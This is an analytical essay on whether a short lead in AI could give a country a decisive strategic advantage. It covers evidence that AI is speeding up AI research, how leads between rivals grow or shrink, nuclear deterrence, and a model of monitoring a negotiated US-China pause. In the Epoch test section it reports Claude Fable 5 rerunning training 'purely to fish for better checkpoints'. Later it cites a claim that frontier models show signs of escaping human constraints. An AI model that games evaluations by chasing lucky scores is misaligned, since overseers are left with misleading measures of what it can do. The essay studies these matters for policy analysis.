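The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". He had in mind a single AI or the project that built it, but strategists now apply the idea to countries. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the opposition. A technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

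The argument that a short lead in AI could bring such an advantage has three steps. AI speeds up AI research, so each generation of models helps developers build the next one sooner. The leader benefits most and pulls away from its rivals. It then turns its lead into power before they can respond.

The conclusion requires all three steps, so someone who gives each step an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion a one-in-eight chance.

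### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AISI's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, describes AI agents that write code, repair research systems and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge results. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement if it runs without human involvement. AISI is uncertain how fast the loop will move and sees reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

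The best evidence so far comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, training compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

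Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the main measurement, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

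Outsiders cannot check most of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, the company has valuable know-how that its rivals lack, and not everything spreads quickly between developers.

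Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Internal models make that reading harder to defend. Another explanation for faster progress, from Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, is that reasoning models appear to improve two to three times as fast as other models. But METR's earlier period already included about a year of reasoning models, so the switch to them can explain only part of the change METR found.

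A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger gain for researchers. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic are fourfold yearly growth in compute spending and threefold growth in efficiency, or 12-fold in effective compute. Doubling the pace means achieving two years' growth in one, which is 12² = 144-fold. If compute still grows fourfold, efficiency has to grow 36-fold instead of threefold, and

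log(36) ÷ log(3) ≈ 3.3.

Researchers would have to find improvements about 3.3 times as fast. Cotra's own range is two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labor and compute for experiments are equally important:

research speed = √(labor × compute for experiments).

With the same compute, researchers need nine times the labor to work three times as fast. Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI now has to multiply their labor by about ten to triple their speed. Anthropic staff have informally put the figure at about 12.

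Thomas Kwa, also of METR, stresses that AI coding tools speed up only part of a researcher's work. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half cannot go any faster, even instant coding would only double the researcher's output. In Cotra's formula, efficiency would then improve √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would be only 1.2 times as fast. METR's twofold estimate is therefore plausible only if AI helps with much more than coding, or if something besides AI caused much of the acceleration.

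Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and asked for a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently developed that method, and neither model had seen it.

With an adjustment for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models did not match the human method, although they had probably seen it during training.

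This test covered only one human method, and its result is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. There is fairly strong evidence that AI speeds up research, but the evidence for a loop that runs without people is still weak.

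The speed-up could nevertheless compound. Better models would save more labor, which would produce better models sooner. A simple extrapolation by Cotra leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the pace can keep rising only if AI adds labor faster than discoveries become harder. If its contribution stopped growing, progress would slow again.

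Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this possibility. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

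### Does the leader pull away?

A leader can speed up without gaining months on its rivals. If AI doubles the pace of a leader that is eight months ahead, and the follower's pace doubles once its own models reach the same level, the capability gap doubles but the lag stays at eight months.

If the pace on both sides eventually rose tenfold, an eight-month lag would equal 80 months of progress at the old pace, or almost seven years. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used similar reasoning against the view that rivals would always stay close enough to balance the leader. Kokotajlo thought that a lead of 30 years of ordinary progress had been enough for some countries to dominate others. If AI made technology advance 10 times as fast, a 3-year lead could therefore be enough, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 years could be.

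The argument fails if know-how also leaks faster. Suppose progress and copying both speed up tenfold, so the lag falls from eight months to 0.8 months. The leader is then ahead by eight months of progress at the old rate, the same as before. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later called one of the essay's key arguments importantly flawed and replaced it with an improved version.

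Chinese developers can use AI in their research too, as Moonshot did with an early version of Kimi K3. But they have less compute for experiments, and they cannot distill a model that an American company keeps to itself. METR studied only Anthropic, so its estimate doesn't show whether Chinese developers are accelerating at a similar rate.

The lag in hacking held roughly steady between July and December while models on both sides became much more capable, which fits the eight-month example. The American lead on Artificial Analysis' index grew in November, which could be the start of a breakaway or just reflect the timing of releases. So far the evidence is better for a growing distance in capability than for a growing lag.

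### Can a lead become power in time?

Asia Society objects that AI has no finish line. This would defeat the argument only if the leader had to stay ahead forever, and a country that disarmed its rivals during a brief lead would not have to. Sullivan and Feldman treat an insurmountable lead as an extreme case, not as their starting assumption.

Fast copying is a stronger objection, because it shortens the time the leader has to act. If a Chinese company can match a model after six months and the United States needs a year to turn that model into military power, the advantage disappears before the United States can use it. Other countries could also band together against the leader, as Kokotajlo's opponents expected.

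Nuclear weapons make domination harder still, because the dominant country must be safe from retaliation as well as able to destroy its rival. If a country has 600 warheads and its rival destroys 98 percent of them in a surprise attack, the 12 that survive could still destroy several cities. Few leaders would take that risk on the advice of an AI system that nobody had tried in war. AI might help an attacker track submarines and mobile missiles or disrupt the orders to launch, but a country that feared this could disperse its forces or prepare to fire sooner.

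Deterrence does less to stop smaller gains. The leading country could steal secrets, disable some networks or dominate new industries without threatening the survival of a nuclear-armed rival. A short lead could therefore be very valuable without being decisive in Bostrom's sense.

Slow institutions are another obstacle. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than model capabilities will.

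Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many AI executives rate the potential high and ignore the obstacles. Defenders of existing professions and rules do the opposite. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. For example, even if AI designs drugs faster, clinical trials still take years. They regard this as the start of the analysis, because governments could look for ways to speed up trials.

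They also take recursive self-improvement seriously but see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones. When they tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they put more weight on society's resilience than on keeping models out of the wrong hands.

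Their position does not fit Sullivan and Feldman's table, because the table's first question combines how capable AI becomes with how quickly it changes the world. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a country could have extremely capable models for years before its hospitals, factories and armies changed much. Sullivan and Feldman would put that country in one of the first four worlds, but the gap to watch would be the gap in AI use.

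Institutions slow some activities less than others. A company that uses AI to improve its own AI needs few outside approvals, and intelligence agencies can start using a new hacking model within weeks. If a short lead ever gives a country power before its rivals respond, it will probably be through activities like these, not through weapons that take years to build.

### What the next dollar should buy

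In a simple model of how these beliefs affect spending, a government can use the same sum to buy either one more month of lead in AI models or one more percentage point of adoption. Adoption here means the share of the economy's work that uses AI.

The value of adoption accumulates with every year of use. Suppose an extra point of adoption is worth 1 unit if it lasts ten years. If a rapid takeoff (a sudden acceleration to superintelligence) makes the earlier investment obsolete after three years, that point is worth only 0.3 units.

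The value of a lead in a takeoff is a step. The leader needs 12 months to turn its lead into lasting power. If it has them, it wins a prize worth 200 units, and otherwise it wins nothing. Nobody knows how long the lead will be when the takeoff begins, so let any length from 0 to 20 months be equally likely. The chance that it exceeds 12 months is 8 ÷ 20 = 40 percent. An extra month shifts the range to between 1 and 21 months and raises the chance to 45 percent, so it is worth

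0.05 × 200 = 10 units.

Without a takeoff, let the extra month be worth 0.1. If p is the probability of a rapid takeoff, then

value of a month = 10p + 0.1(1 − p)

value of a point = 0.3p + 1(1 − p).

The last column of the table assumes that deterrence or other obstacles let only one in ten sufficiently long leads win the prize:

| Chance of rapid takeoff | Extra point of adoption | Extra month of lead | Extra month, with strong obstacles |
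|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 3.07 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 6.04 | 0.64 |

The values are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the prize is large. The break-even point is about an 8.5 percent chance of a takeoff, so an official whose estimate rises from 5 to 10 percent should switch the next dollar from adoption to models. With strong obstacles, the break-even point rises to 56 percent. Two officials who agree that superintelligence is fairly likely can still disagree about spending because they disagree about nuclear deterrence.

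An extra month also has value only if it can raise the lead above the threshold. If copying always keeps the lead under ten months, an extra month raises that limit to 11, which is still below the 12-month threshold. The extra month would then have no value in a takeoff, however likely the takeoff was.

How well a country uses AI can matter in a takeoff too. If better-prepared agencies needed 11 months instead of 12 to turn a lead into power, the chance of success would rise from 40 to 45 percent, the same gain as from an extra month of lead. Connecting a military's databases or training its officers could therefore be as valuable as better models, even to someone who expects superintelligence soon. Adoption in restaurants and insurance offices would contribute far less.

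Chips can serve either goal. Suppose the same sum spent on data centers bought half a month of lead and half a point of adoption. In every row of the table, that purchase would be worth the average of a full month of lead and a full point of adoption, so it would never be the best or the worst. But an operator can move chips from serving customers to research when the evidence changes, while a government cannot easily turn a training program for hospital staff into a better model. This flexibility gives a government that is unsure which world it is in a reason to favor compute, and it fits Sullivan and Feldman's preference for policies that work in several worlds.

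### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

Most of the evidence, including Chan's testimony and the targets of the AI Plus plan, suggests that Beijing puts adoption first. The plan runs to 2035, which would be odd if Beijing's leaders expected superintelligence to transform everything by 2030.

Beijing's handling of American chips also suggests that it expects a long contest. Leaving some 600,000 Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong makes sense if the contest will last for decades and China needs its own chip industry, but it would be a serious mistake if the contest could end within three years. Officials may also have had other reasons, such as distrust of American hardware, so this is only indirect evidence of what they believe.

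In 2026, Chinese companies were racing with limited help from a state that had other priorities. Moonshot and DeepSeek were training models near the frontier, and officials told companies to use their scarce H200s for training. Sullivan and Feldman allow for such differences between companies and the government but still want a single answer for the country as a whole.

Official thinking shows signs of changing. "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" (Qiushi, November 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to "Trump on superintelligence" (LessWrong, November 2026).

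An essay in a party journal shows that such ideas have become acceptable at a high level, but not that Xi Jinping shares them or that funding will follow. The essay is also about global governance, so its intended readers may include foreign governments that China wants to influence.

Fear of superintelligence does not necessarily lead to a race either. Leaders who see it mainly as a weapon would want to get it first, but leaders who think nobody could control it would have a reason to slow everyone down. Sullivan and Feldman's table records only whether China races, so readers cannot use it to tell a government that dismisses superintelligence from one that fears it.

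If China decided to race, its use of chips would probably change before its official statements did. Beijing could let the H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland, concentrate compute in one or two companies, and stop those companies from publishing their best models. In November the chips were still in Hong Kong, and Moonshot publicly released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

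## A negotiated pause: which gap an agreement would depend on

Leaders who fear that nobody could control superintelligence might prefer a joint pause to a race. Each country would need enough time to respond if the other secretly continued development, but the two would not have to be equally advanced. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much time there would be and how it would change during the pause.

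One proposal of this kind is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about the future of AI. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and developers could train models only in audited clusters.

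### How a cheating follower catches up

Gan models a leader and a follower during a future period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Both are generic actors, and the model's numbers are illustrative assumptions, not estimates for the United States and China.

The follower starts with a lag of six months. Compute doubles every six months in both countries, even during a pause, because they keep installing chips. A country's research capacity is how fast its compute lets it improve its models by its own efforts. It grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles it. The follower also learns from the leader. This spillover (Gan calls it diffusion) closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6 percent in the baseline:

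follower's monthly progress = own research + spillover rate × remaining gap.

The central quantity is the catch-up time, which is how long a cheating follower needs to reach the level at which the leader paused. It can be much longer than the lag, because the follower has less and less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed,

catch-up time = ln(1 + initial spillover ÷ own research) ÷ spillover rate.

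Suppose the gap is 6 points and the follower initially gains 1 point a month. If all of its progress comes from its own research, it catches up in six months. If 0.2 points come from its own research and 0.8 at first from spillover, the monthly spillover rate is 0.8 ÷ 6 = 0.133 of the remaining gap, and catching up takes ln(5) ÷ 0.133 ≈ 12 months. The first 3 points take about four months and the last 3 about eight.

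### The same lag, different catch-up times

In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve. All four followers in the table start six months behind:

| Share of initial progress from spillover | Research capacity relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (baseline) | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
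| 41% (half the spillover) | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| None, with the leader's compute | 1.00 | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

The first three followers are also improving equally fast when the pause begins, so no one could tell from their lags or recent progress which would be the most dangerous cheater. The baseline follower relies so heavily on copying that its own research moves only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. The third follower copies nothing and has half the leader's compute.

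Without spillover, the catch-up time in months is

12 × log₂(1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) × 2^(−d/12) ÷ κ),

where L is the lag in months, d is how many months the pause has lasted, and κ is the follower's research capacity divided by the leader's. A follower with the leader's compute and a lag of 11.6 months needs 6.9 months to catch up at the start of a pause. So does one with half the compute and a lag of 7.3 months, or a quarter of the compute and a lag of 4.9 months.

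In the formula, catch-up time also depends on how concentrated compute is. At Parrack's compute ratio of 3.5 to one between leading American and Chinese developers, with an eight-month lag and no spillover, one Chinese developer would need about 9 months to catch up. Three such developers pooling their chips in a secret project would need about 6 months. These are rough illustrations, because Gan's model describes a later stage of AI, but they suggest that inspectors should watch how much compute a country could bring together unnoticed.

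If the leader halves spillover and the follower's own research stays the same, the baseline catch-up time rises from 12 to 14.9 months. If the follower makes up the loss with its own research, as in the table's second row, the time falls to 7.6 months. The American crackdown on distillation could therefore make a later pause safer or more fragile, depending on how much it pushes Chinese developers to build up their own research.

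### Why reviews must become more frequent

During a pause that both countries respect, the capability gap stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more chips. In the baseline, the catch-up time falls by more than half in two years. Tests of the two countries' models would not reveal this change.

A cheater could begin just after an inspection. Even if every inspection were certain to find a secret project,

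longest safe interval between reviews = catch-up time − time the leader needs to restart.

If the leader needs two months to restart, the intervals are:

| Time since the pause began | Baseline | Half the spillover | No spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 months | 5.6 months | 4.0 months |
| 12 months | 6.6 months | 2.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 24 months | 3.7 months | 0.6 months | None |

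In the baseline, reviews every six months would be enough for the first year but not by the end of the second. In the last column, the follower would eventually overtake the leader even if the leader learned of the cheating on the first day. In Gan's equations, the interval shrinks only because compute grows, so a freeze on new chips would stop it from shrinking. But the same chips serve ordinary customers, so a freeze would also limit economic use.

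Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for the monitoring. In the example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A cheater whom the other side catches in time ends up in the race. If p is the chance of that, cheating does not pay as long as

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5,

so p must be at least 32 percent. This is enough to deter a government that cares only about average payoffs, but an attempt at cheating would still succeed about two times in three. A country that could not accept that risk would need more monitoring.

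Keeping the same chance of detection costs more as the catch-up time shrinks. With Gan's figures, monitoring is worth its cost only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. The baseline agreement lasts until month 18.9, the agreement with half the spillover lasts until month 2.5, and the one without spillover never starts. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the baseline to month 31.8, while doubling it would make any agreement impossible. Requiring both countries to do the same verified safety research would extend the baseline to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both. Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

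Gan chose these payoffs without evidence, so the dates are not forecasts. The calculation also deals mostly with cheating by the follower, but China would need protection against American cheating too. Gan first assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret American advance. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the baseline agreement ends at month 12.4.

### What negotiators would have to know

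The baseline's 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Both it and the six-month lag come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan calculated how much spillover would make them consistent. In the simpler version with constant research speed, a 12-month catch-up time implies that spillover provides 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lag is four months, but 58 percent if it is eight. Nobody has measured this share for Chinese developers.

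Negotiators would not know the exact lag either, since different tests have put Chinese models four to eight months behind. A follower with half the leader's compute and no spillover would need 4.4 months to catch up from a four-month lag and 7.3 months from an eight-month lag. Gan's 6.9-month threshold lies between these catch-up times, so whether an agreement seemed workable could depend on measurement error alone. Negotiators would also need to test unreleased models, which might be further ahead.

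Another difficulty is that Gan puts all capability on one scale. Kimi K3 was about one and a half months behind on one index and about five months behind on another. A country that trails overall might be level in hacking, where its catch-up time would be zero because any secret progress would put it ahead. The agreement would then depend on how large a lead would have to be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, Gan's agreement could never start, but if it took 12 months, the agreement could last until month 12.4. Negotiators would therefore need a separate estimate for each dangerous ability.

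Gan assumes that a cheater can run its whole research program in secret. If it could hide only a quarter of its chips, its research would run at half speed, and the third follower in the first table would need 10.4 months instead of 6.0. But inspectors may not know how many chips China has, because smugglers have brought in many.

Being overtaken for a while also may not be a disaster for the leader. In the baseline, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a 36-month pause, the leader still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. The follower gains from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead before then, for example to break into networks.

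The benefits of a pause are uncertain too. In Gan's scenario, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a 24-month joint pause with safety research lowers this to 7 percent. Both figures assume that the first country to reach the final level ends the danger from the other country's AI. If that danger remains, the chances are 99 percent with a race and 79 percent with the pause.

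### What the two governments have agreed

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to limit what they develop. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

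ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House published nearly the same text but called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and scheduled the next exchange "by" November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not show that the dialogue is about AI that far surpasses humans.

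Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

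The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It presents human control as Xi's proposal, whereas Bessent described a commitment by both leaders. Trump rejected global AI regulation the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

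Bessent's wording leaves the scope open. A rule for all military decisions would cover every drone strike, while a rule for major actions might cover only the order to begin a campaign. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

A promise to keep human approval in targeting depends little on the lag between the two countries' models. Both countries already have models that could help choose targets, and an armed force could remove the approval step by changing its software. Inspectors who count chips would not notice that change. The gap in military integration matters more, because the force that has already connected its sensors, weapons and AI could switch to autonomous operation faster.

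### Whether a small gap makes agreement easier

A small gap might help an agreement because neither country can expect to win a race. If the gap is large, the leader gives up a likely victory by pausing, and the follower may refuse to accept a permanent disadvantage. Asia Times (2026) reports that in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their explanation fits this argument.

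Gan's model partly supports it. In the baseline, each country would get an equal share of control after a race. If the leader would get 60 percent instead, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, and the agreement ends at month 2.9 rather than month 18.9.

The opposing argument is that a small gap makes cheating more tempting, because a secret project needs less time to get ahead. A follower with the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. On this view, a lead is protection. Bessent similarly called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

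Both arguments can be right, because one concerns the expected result of an open race and the other the speed of a secret project. In Gan's examples, the two effects can nearly cancel out. A baseline follower that expects only 40 percent of control keeps the agreement until month 2.9, and one with half the spillover and an equal share until month 2.5. An agreement lasts longest when neither country expects to win a race but a secret project would still need a long time to catch up.

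Whether the gap is growing or shrinking matters as well as its size. A pause preserves the current gap, so each government will compare that gap with the one it expects if the race continues. In November 2026 the American lead on Artificial Analysis' index was growing. If both governments expected it to keep growing, China would have a reason to accept a pause soon, and the United States would have a reason to wait.
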